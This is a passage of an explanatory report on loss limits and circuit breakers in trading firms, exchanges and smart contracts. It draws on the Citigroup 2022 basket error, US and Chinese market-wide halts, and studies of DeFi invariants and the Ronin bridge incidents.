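Under RTS 6, a firm must block orders that could breach its own risk thresholds, and it could set one of those thresholds as a daily loss. It must count every order toward its pre-trade limits as soon as it sends the order, much like the reservations described earlier. It must also have a kill switch that cancels its unexecuted orders.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds of an event. A firm losing $10 million a minute would lose about $830,000 in five seconds, but the larger risk is that nobody acts on the alert.

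### Where the industry puts loss limits

FIA recommends several layers of control, in which the trading firm, its broker and the exchange can each apply their own version of the same check. An oversized order that gets past one may still fail at the next. FIA treats pre-trade checks as the main defence against faulty systems. It calls a cap on positions during the day a "speed bump", because a system often lacks accurate data on positions the firm has built up through other channels.

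After each trade, firms can compare their records with a drop copy, a separate report from the exchange. This can reveal trades that a firm's software missed or recorded wrongly.

Daily loss limits are also checked after the trade, because a customer may use several trading systems or brokers and no single system has all the information beforehand. FIA classes these limits as credit controls, which help a broker manage the risk that a customer can't pay. It recommends that the broker and customer talk when a limit is near. That could work for a loss that builds up over hours, but Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

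### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

One of the fullest public records of such controls in use concerns an error at Citigroup's London trading business. Two UK regulators investigated it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give matching accounts of the morning of the error.

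A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a Citigroup trader set out to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The system had separate fields for the basket's dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

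The screen also had a field for checking the basket's value, but the data feed behind it had failed. The system substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them. FIA's 2024 guidance recommends blocking orders while market data look wrong, which might have stopped the basket.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss all at once with one click. The trader did so without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed a remaining total of about $196 billion.

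The order management system had these limits:

| What the limit applied to | Hard limit | Soft limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Quantity in one order | 200 million shares | None listed |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | None for this type of order | 30% |
| Value of the whole basket | None | $100 million |

The lack of a hard limit on the basket mattered most. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders fitted under the $2 billion limit, even though the total was more than 7,000 times what the trader intended. The limit on single orders would have allowed a basket of $698 billion, since each of the 349 orders could be worth up to $2 billion.

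The soft limit on the basket triggered, but because the data feed had failed, the warning showed only that the system couldn't find the basket's value. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read the warning.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on baskets from 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole basket, which seems right because the soft limit triggered even without the data. According to the FCA, a hard limit of 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume would also have blocked every order. Citigroup had such a limit, but it applied only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

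### How $444 billion became $1.4 billion

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's systems therefore stopped $255 billion before trading began, though $7 billion of that was stopped for reasons unrelated to a limit. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day in line with each stock's usual trading volume. This pace and the suspensions kept sales to $1.4 billion, less than 1 percent of what the algorithm had received.

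One of the controls that suspended orders stopped sales of a stock after its price moved by a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Staff had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

Within six seconds of the first order's arrival at 8:56:40, a monitoring screen at Citigroup showed 284 alerts, one for each order. But the team that usually watched the screen was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk noticed that the market was falling, and it called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. It didn't initially connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. A separate risk team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the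 selling had stopped, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by chance at 9:07, while checking the desk's overall position. The trader expected the desk to be long $1.075 billion, meaning it would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it was short $800 million, and the short position was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the algorithm had started.

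A limit on the desk's net position might not have triggered any sooner. A limit of $1.075 billion in either direction would also have allowed the $800 million. A loss cap could have triggered late too, because a firm's own trading can make its position look profitable at first, as in Knight's case.

An index of large European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent from its previous close within five minutes of when trading in the basket began. Citigroup lost $48 million and agreed to settle with both regulators, which fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

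Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added the 95 percent volume limit and a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London. It had also cut the hard limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 percent. These limits would stop a repeat of the same mistake, but not every smaller one. If a trader typed one extra zero, the resulting $580 million basket would fall below the hard limit on baskets, and its orders would average less than $2 million each. Only the $100 million soft limit on baskets would probably be triggered.

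### Warnings before the error

Citigroup had reason to distrust its soft limits well before 2022. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode these limits in the order management system. After a minor incident that November, a trader said that the pop-up warning appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People who often see warnings about harmless problems can come to dismiss serious ones, just as false stops lead people to switch off a breaker.

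An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 resembled Knight's failure more closely. Earlier that year, Citigroup had removed some checks from its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this change also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. In May, the router began generating orders for one company's shares at about 600 a second, and it created more than a million before staff stopped it. Citigroup's monitoring did not detect the problem because the disabled check no longer sent alerts, so it was an exchange that noticed it.

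The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. A test that followed an oversized basket from the order screen to the exchange could have shown that no hard limit applied to the basket's total value.

### Limits that staff lifted or set too high

In August 2013, Goldman Sachs's systems mistakenly sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. Circuit breakers meant to shut off outgoing orders once messages exceeded a certain rate took effect, but the SEC found that an employee lifted several of the blocks. It also found that Goldman hadn't properly explained its policy on them to the staff responsible.

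The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee believed he had the authority and that no one objected. The orders led to trades in about 1.5 million options contracts, covering 150 million shares. Exchanges can reverse some such damage under their procedures for erroneous trades, and ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that many of the trades were later cancelled. Goldman paid a $7 million fine.

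A better price check could have stopped thousands of the orders, which were all priced at $1. Goldman had narrower price limits during regular trading hours, but the SEC found that its pre-market limits were unreasonably wide. Knight's price check also had a gap before the market opened.

Under RTS 6, a firm may override a limit and send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade, the risk team must verify it, and a designated person must approve it. Citigroup's own policy also required approval for changes to certain limits, but its equity derivatives traders didn't know this. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they changed the maximum trade value in one pricing system about 985 times without approval, and 31 of those changes were increases.

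Limits can also be too high to matter. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over erroneous orders that had disrupted trading on at least 15 occasions. Merrill had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that usually traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of normal trading without triggering the limit. Checking only that Merrill had a maximum order size would not have revealed the problem.

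### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them at an internal gateway, so orders that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm.

The weaknesses mostly concerned the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for each control, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how the controls worked. Simulation tests at some firms covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on their suppliers' simulations.

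These results are more representative than a list of fines, but they come from only ten firms, and the FCA based much of the review on the firms' self-assessments. It also requested data and held meetings, but it didn't publish the levels of the limits or how often they triggered, so an "adequate" limit can't be compared with, say, Merrill's 5 million shares. In the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a public records request that September, the regulator said it had used attestations to ensure progress at two of the firms and had made no further data requests since the review.

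ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, coordinated a wider review of pre-trade controls with national regulators in 2024. The review was a response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with Citigroup's error. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

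The briefing's guidance isn't binding, but it addresses several of the failures described above:

- A limit that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around one by splitting a blocked order into smaller pieces.
- Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order's details again, and repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff.
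- When an algorithm splits a parent order into child orders, checking each child order separately isn't enough. The firm should also check that the child orders don't add up to more than the parent.

The last of these is a limit on a total, and ESMA says it is meant to prevent loops in the algorithm that executes the orders. Knight's router once had such a count. But ESMA's briefing, like the US rule and RTS 6, doesn't call for firms to cap losses.

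### Trading that uses AI

ESMA notes that some firms use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce the signals that their trading software acts on, often without human intervention. It expects firms to consider the risks of these signals when setting limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

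These are expectations, not findings about how well limits have held. The FCA's published review doesn't discuss AI. FIA says its recommended controls apply to AI as well as to older technology. That is plausible for limits on dollars or orders, which work the same way whatever produced the order. It is less clear for thresholds based on a strategy's past behaviour. If a retrained model trades more often or in larger amounts, the old threshold could block legitimate orders, but raising it could let errors through.

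### The limits that worked

These cases don't show how often limits fail, because regulators publish cases in which something went wrong, and few of those concern automated trading. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, described the Citigroup case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. That could mean serious failures are rare, or that they rarely lead to a fine.

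When a limit works, often only the firm's own records show it. Citigroup's hard limits blocked $248 billion in orders, and this became public because other orders got through. In their notices, neither regulator says whether New York's limit on baskets stopped any mistakes in the nine years before the London error, or how many legitimate baskets it delayed.

Public evidence about loss limits is even scarcer. Knight automatically shut down some strategies that exceeded their loss limits, but the SEC's order doesn't give the amount of money this saved. The failures at Citigroup, Goldman and Merrill involved limits on orders, prices and message rates, so they don't show whether a loss cap would have worked.

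ESMA now expects firms to record at least the number of times each pre-trade control triggers, and to use these figures when reviewing their limits. To estimate how well a limit works, a firm would also need to record which blocked orders were mistakes and which mistakes got through.

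## What do exchange-wide trading halts prevent, and what do they cost?

A trading firm's limits cover only its own orders. In a falling market, hundreds of firms can push prices much lower through their combined selling, even if each stays within its limits and every program works as intended. No single firm controls this price change, so exchanges run circuit breakers, which stop trading for everyone once prices have moved by a set amount.

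Exchange-wide trading halts are meant to interrupt selling that causes more selling. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare such selling to a bank run. Investors sell because they expect others to sell, and a pause gives buyers time to arrive and everyone time to check whether any news justifies the fall in prices. Circuit breakers are the standard tool for this, but Bongaerts and colleagues call them "ill-understood and understudied".

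### Market-wide halts

In the US, the market-wide breaker measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. The exchanges and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describe the mechanism in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A central data service checks the index once a second and announces any breach. The exchange that lists each share then halts trading in it, and the options exchanges halt too. Futures trade at CME, whose staff had to halt them by hand in March 2020. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

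The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times. They introduced the circuit breaker in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in one day, and set the thresholds in index points. By October 1997 the first threshold was a fall of 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that this was only 4.54 percent. The Dow fell that far by 2:36 p.m. on 27 October, triggering the first halt. After trading resumed it fell another 200 points and hit the second threshold at 3:30, which closed the market for the day.

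The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent, which were too high to stop trading in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent. Even a 10 percent fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because it would have come after 2:30 p.m., when the first threshold no longer applied. A separate control at CME paused E-mini futures for five seconds at about 2:45 p.m. Prices rebounded within minutes, but a single case isn't enough to establish that the pause was the reason. Today's thresholds date from the reforms that followed the May 2010 fall.

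Trading halts don't limit how far prices can fall. Prices can reopen lower after a halt, and because each day's decline is measured from the previous close, the index could fall 6.9 percent two days in a row without triggering a halt.

### Price bands on single stocks

A second control limits how fast one stock can move. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains it with a large company's stock at $25 (LULD stands for "limit up/limit down"):

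1. The data service averages the stock's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price, here $25.
2. It sets a band of 5 percent on either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. Trades outside the band aren't allowed.
3. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters a 15-second "limit state".
4. If those offers trade or their owners cancel them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses the stock for five minutes, which it can extend by another five, according to the LULD Plan.

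The same happens in reverse at the upper band. Bands are 10 percent for most smaller companies' stocks and wider for stocks priced at $3 or less.

The reference price follows the market, so the band moves with it and limits only sudden changes. A stock that falls steadily by 4 percent every five minutes stays inside its band, yet loses 39 percent in an hour.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a day. Limit states rose 29 percent from 2024 and pauses rose 22 percent, but the committee saw no need to adjust the bands. Its counts don't separate pauses that prevented a trade at a mistaken price from those that delayed a justified price change.

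On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, according to a later count by SEC staff. That is about as many as in 30 average days of 2025. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. A fund's price should match the value of its shares, but traders struggled to calculate that value while many of the shares were paused or hadn't opened. Some funds fell far below what their holdings were worth. Each pause followed the rules for its own stock, but together the pauses made other prices less reliable. The market-wide breaker never triggered, because the S&P 500 fell by less than 6 percent that day.

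### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide breaker after a turbulent 2015. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 major stocks would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes how the index reached both thresholds on 4 January 2016, the rule's first day, hitting the second only seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

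The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. The US rules had a similar flaw in 1997, and according to the MWCB Working Group's history, some people believed at the time that this flaw added to the selling.

But investors in China had other reasons to sell. Economic data were weak, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. Share prices kept falling that month after the breaker was removed.

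### The United States, March 2020

As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 percent threshold four times in eight trading days:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but the decline never reached 13 percent. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most stocks in the index had completed their opening auctions.

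The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm and recommended keeping the thresholds. All the stocks in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as a normal January opening, so buyers and sellers were still participating. Quoted prices also became steadier after trading resumed.

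That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because volatility often drops after an extreme moment even without a halt. In its detailed analysis, the group also found that volatility in company shares fell only to the level of other turbulent days that spring, but in its conclusions it reported a fall to the calmer level of January. The group was also judging its members' own rules, with advice from large trading firms.

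A study published in May 2022 by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, compared measures such as returns, trading costs and the balance of buy and sell orders before and after halts. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reported the federation's conclusion that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed.

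Hui Chen of MIT, who has studied the same halts, is less convinced that the market needed them. He told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without a halt. If he is right, people with good reasons to trade probably had to wait unnecessarily.

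### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt could also worsen the fall before it. In this *magnet effect*, traders who see prices approaching the threshold hurry to sell while they still can, and their selling makes the halt more likely.

In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave an early version of the argument that the prospect of a halt can make prices fall further. Suppose a pension fund has to raise cash today and plans to spread its sales over the afternoon. If the index is down 6 percent at noon, a halt might stop the fund from finishing, so it sells everything now. Fewer buyers are available at noon than over the whole afternoon, so the same sales lower prices more.

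A modest rise in volatility can make a halt much more likely when the index is near the threshold. Suppose the index is down 6 percent, and its moves over the rest of the day have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. By the reflection principle, used earlier for a firm's breaker, the chance of reaching the 7 percent threshold is about 32 percent. If fear of a halt raises the standard deviation to 1.5 points, the chance is about 50 percent.

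Chen and colleagues showed that the effect can arise even in a market that otherwise works perfectly. In their model, optimistic and pessimistic investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, the share price is roughly an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If optimists with 90 percent of the wealth value the share at $110, and pessimists with the other 10 percent value it at $90, the price is about $108.

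Once the market closes, nobody can adjust their holdings. A further fall could then ruin optimists who still owe money, so they sell shares to pay off their debts before the close. Only the pessimists are left to buy, so the price at the close has to be low enough for them, and it drops to $90 even though they have only a tenth of the wealth. Since everyone can foresee this, the optimists start selling earlier, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile well before the threshold.

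The effect is stronger when there are fewer pessimists. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the price would start near $100 and could not fall as far.

In the basic model the market stays closed until the end of the day, as it did after China's second threshold, so a 15-minute halt should have a weaker effect. A tight threshold also has some benefit in the model, because it makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer. According to the abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm if they trade mainly to share risk, and more good if their trading is mainly irrational speculation.

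### Evidence for and against

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tests the model on trades in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. Consistent with the model, as the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, with volatility rising faster close to the threshold.

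The exchanges' evidence, however, suggests that an approaching halt does not pull prices towards its threshold. The federation found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. According to Global Trading, the federation's sample consisted of stocks near the cut-off for membership of the S&P 500. The MWCB Working Group argued that a magnet effect would have drawn prices to the thresholds, but on 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back, and on the halt days it fell past 7 percent and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

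This argument doesn't really address the theory, which predicts that prices fall faster as a halt approaches, but not that they stay at the threshold afterwards. Three of the four halts also began within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush during normal trading hours. The better test is 18 March, when the index fell for two hours before the halt. In the five minutes shortly before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January levels for most types of stock. This is evidence against a panic, but it comes from only one day.

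Chen and colleagues have far more data, but cause and effect are harder to establish. The market nears a threshold only after a large fall, and large falls tend to bring volatility and heavy trading with or without a breaker. Bad news could produce the same pattern. A market-wide halt also stops every stock, leaving no unaffected stocks for comparison.

The rules create some useful comparisons. After 3:25 p.m., a market that is down 6 percent no longer faces a halt at 7 percent, so volatility caused by the threshold should drop at that time. But the index fell by 6 percent or more on only five days between 2013 and the working group's 2021 report. Single-stock bands offer many more cases. The largest 1,000 or so companies have 5 percent bands and most others have 10 percent, so researchers could compare similar companies on either side of the cutoff. The results might not hold for market-wide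 halts, though, because investors can still trade other stocks when one is paused.

### New rules for overnight trading and AI

The latest change extends price bands to overnight trading, which US exchanges are due to start on 6 December 2026. In August the SEC approved temporary bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) uses two reference prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The upper band is 20 percent above the higher price, and the lower band is 20 percent below the lower price. If a stock closes at $100 and its last trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $96, it can trade between $76.80 and $120 overnight.

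These bands stay fixed all night. Reaching one doesn't trigger an automatic pause, although the listing exchange can halt the stock. If news at midnight makes the $100 stock worth $60, nobody can sell it for less than $76.80 until 4 a.m. Participants in an SEC roundtable raised a similar concern, saying that proposed restrictions could leave stocks at unrealistic prices (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). The exchanges plan to revise the bands once they have data.

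The SEC's reason for the overnight bands is that few people trade at night, which makes prices volatile, and it has nothing to do with AI. Central banks and international bodies have raised AI as a possible reason to rethink halts, but they have not yet proposed specific thresholds. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* suggested that regulators and exchanges consider whether AI-driven trading calls for new or modified safeguards, including circuit breakers.

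The Bank of England is studying whether AI agents might all sell at once. Reuters reported in April that the bank's tests would focus on such herding (*Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the bank's deputy governor, describes simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also asks whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She says trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

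Existing halts would apply to a crash caused by AI, because they respond to prices whatever the cause. A kill switch for faulty models would be harder to build, since someone would have to work out which models were at fault while prices were falling.

### Lessons for a single firm's breaker

Some of this experience applies directly to a firm. Chen advises setting thresholds relative to normal volatility, and the 1997 halt shows that a fixed threshold can go out of date. In the earlier example, a $3 million breaker stopped a healthy strategy on 0.27 percent of days. If the firm doubles the strategy's positions and forgets to change the breaker, it will stop the strategy on about 13 percent of days.

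Connected systems also need to stop together. CME's one-minute delay did little damage, but a firm that stops only one side of a hedged trade loses the hedge's protection, as in the earlier example of shares and futures.

The magnet effect mostly doesn't apply to loss caps on autonomous software, because it requires traders who know the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. Knight's faulty router would have sent the same orders wherever the threshold was. But a similar rush could occur among programs that share one cap, if each acts quickly to use what is left before the others do. Giving each program its own allowance removes that incentive.

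A firm can also test its breaker more easily than an exchange can. It can run two copies of the same strategy with different thresholds and compare the results, whereas an exchange has only one market.

The biggest difference is that a market-wide halt freezes everyone's positions, while a firm's own breaker is often designed to sell the firm's, which is impossible during the halt. Suppose a firm held shares worth $100 million at the close before 16 March 2020, and they moved with the index. The firm would have been down about $7 million when trading stopped and about $12.2 million at the day's low. A breaker designed for a 30-second delay would have had to wait at least 15 minutes before it could sell anything.

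## Do limits written into blockchain programs contain thefts?

Researchers can replay a real attack on a blockchain program and see what a given limit would have stopped, because the programs, their limits and every transaction are public. By contrast, trading firms rarely publish how often their limits trigger, and an exchange can't rerun a falling market without its circuit breaker. Attackers can also read a blockchain program's limit beforehand, which makes an attack a harder test of the limit than a software fault is.

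A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital tokens and pay them out according to its code, and anyone can call it. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of smart contracts that offer services such as lending and currency exchange without a bank or broker.

### How a contract limits withdrawals

A withdrawal cap limits how much can leave a smart contract in a given period. A supply cap limits how many tokens a contract may issue, and a borrowing cap limits how much a lending contract may have out on loan. A pause function is a kill switch for withdrawals or other operations. The blockchain cancels all effects of a transaction that fails a check in the code, so these checks work as gates.

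Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, describe a withdrawal cap with an allowance that refills over time. Let a be the allowance left after the last withdrawal, c its maximum and r the refill rate. When someone asks to withdraw an amount q after a time t, the contract does the following:

1. It raises a to a + r·t, or to c if that is lower.
2. If q ≤ a, it pays q and subtracts it from a.
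3. If q > a, it refuses.

Suppose the allowance has a maximum of $1 million and refills at $1 million a day. A withdrawal of $600,000 from a full allowance leaves $400,000. Six hours later the allowance reaches $650,000, so the contract refuses a request for $700,000.

A thief who finds a flaw can take at most c + r·Δ, where c is the full allowance, r is the refill rate and Δ is the time until somebody stops the contract. If somebody stops it after one hour, the maximum loss is about $1.04 million. After a full day it is $2 million, twice the daily refill, because the thief can start with a full allowance.

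In 2023, a group of developers proposed a standard circuit breaker for such contracts, called ERC-7265. When outflows from a DeFi service pass a threshold, it halts withdrawals across the whole service, either by cancelling them or by holding the money until a waiting period ends. QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* explains that the threshold is a percentage so that it doesn't go out of date as the service grows. According to The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*, the standard is meant for services whose code can be upgraded. Whoever controls the upgrades can also remove the breaker.

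### Limits learned from past transactions

*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 kinds of check on 27 attacks from 2020 to 2022, which together cost more than $2 billion. The researchers' tool, Trace2Inv, set limits for each of the 42 contracts involved using 70 percent of that contract's earlier transactions. They then tested the limits on the other 30 percent and on the attack itself.

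| Check | Attacks blocked, out of 27 | Ordinary transactions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each withdrawal | 17 | 0.4% |
| Cap on total supply | 7 | 7.9% |
| Cap on total borrowing | 6 | 12.6% |
| Caller must be an ordinary account, not a contract | 15 | 0.2% |
| Combination that blocked the most attacks | 23 | 3.99% |
| Best combination with under 1% false alarms | 20 | 0.28% |

The caps on running totals did worst, partly because they applied to only about half of the contracts or fewer. They also caused many false alarms, because a healthy service keeps growing and its total eventually passes any fixed maximum based on its past activity.

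Even so, a supply cap could have stopped one of the best-known attacks, on the investment service Harvest Finance in October 2020. The attacker distorted the price of USDC, a token worth about a dollar, on a separate exchange. The attacker then deposited 49.98 million USDC with Harvest, received too many of Harvest's tokens, and redeemed them for 50.30 million USDC. Repeating this cost Harvest about $33.8 million. Each deposit raised the supply of Harvest's tokens from about 128 million to 179 million. With a cap of 160 million tokens, each round would have earned too little to cover the cost of distorting the price.

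The withdrawal cap did better, but it limits each call separately and keeps no running total. The researchers therefore checked by hand whether an attacker who knew about the cap could have adapted. In 12 of the 17 blocked attacks, the attacker could not have made a profit even by adapting, often because the scheme needed to move a large sum at once. In the other five, small changes would have restored the profit. In all ten false alarms the researchers examined, honest users could have got around the cap by splitting their withdrawals, and a thief with stolen keys could do the same.

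The checks cost little to run. In four sample contracts, the combination of checks that raised few false alarms added at most 4.09 percent to computing fees. That figure would fall to an estimated 0.68 percent with a cheaper kind of temporary storage that Ethereum introduced in 2024.

Both combinations depend on rejecting calls from other contracts, and the researchers warned that a planned change to Ethereum would let attackers bypass that check. Ordinary accounts can now carry their own code, so the combinations would probably block fewer attacks today.

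### Studies since Trace2Inv

CrossGuard, a later tool by some of the same researchers, checks the order of calls instead of their size. In *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts* (Chen, Minwalla and colleagues, 2025), they found that 32 of 37 attacks used a sequence of calls that the victim's contracts had never received. CrossGuard allows simple, independent calls and blocks unusual combinations unless the contract's administrators have approved them. It stopped 35 of the 37 attacks, with a false alarm rate of 0.26 percent, and raised fees by 3.53 percent.

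It also needs no transaction history, so it can protect a contract from its first day. But it doesn't cover attacks that need only one call, or thefts by people with administrator access.

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added a handwritten check to each of 28 attacked contracts and reran the original attacks. Every check blocked its attack, but only because the sample excluded 25 other attacks for which they couldn't write a working check. Counting those, they succeeded in 28 of 53 cases.

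Most of the checks concern a single call, such as who is making it or what price it uses. Only a few cap a running total, such as the total supply of a token called Uerii.

The checks left 98.3 percent of 108,637 earlier transactions unchanged, but two contracts supplied about 93 percent of those transactions. Results for other contracts were much worse. At the investment service Yearn, the check would have blocked 88 of 93 earlier calls, all from a program doing routine maintenance. Some of the other blocked transactions were thefts or rescues, so not every block was a false alarm.

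Automatic tools are still poor at finding these checks. The three tools Bobadilla and colleagues could run, which didn't include Trace2Inv, found only 2 of the 28.

### Ronin, 6 August 2024

Ronin is a blockchain used mainly for games. Its *bridge* lets users move tokens to and from Ethereum by locking them on one blockchain and issuing copies on the other. In August 2024, an update to the bridge left the required weight of approving votes at zero, so the bridge accepted any signature, according to Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge*. Hackers withdrew about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, together worth about $12 million.

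That was the most a single transaction could withdraw, and HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, credits the limit with preventing a potentially far larger theft. Ronin made a similar claim in a statement relayed by Coinlive, which also says that the bridge paused about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal. The hackers were "white hats", who look for flaws in order to report them. They returned the money and received a $500,000 reward, as The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reported. (MEV bots are programs that profit from the order in which a blockchain processes transactions.)

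The limit deserves less credit than these accounts give it, because a cap on one withdrawal doesn't prevent another. The loss may have stayed at $12 million because the hackers were honest. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds, so a thief would have had about 200 chances to repeat the withdrawal before the pause, unless another limit prevented it.

In March 2022, thieves used five stolen keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC from Ronin. Under the 2024 limits, they would have needed about 57 withdrawals, but they had plenty of time to make them because nobody detected the theft for six days.

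### What a cumulative limit might have saved

Ahmadvand and colleagues, at the Monad Foundation, modelled 72 attacks on bridges between 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. They gave each bridge the allowance from the earlier example and assumed that someone stopped it after an hour. In the model, total losses fell to $123 million.

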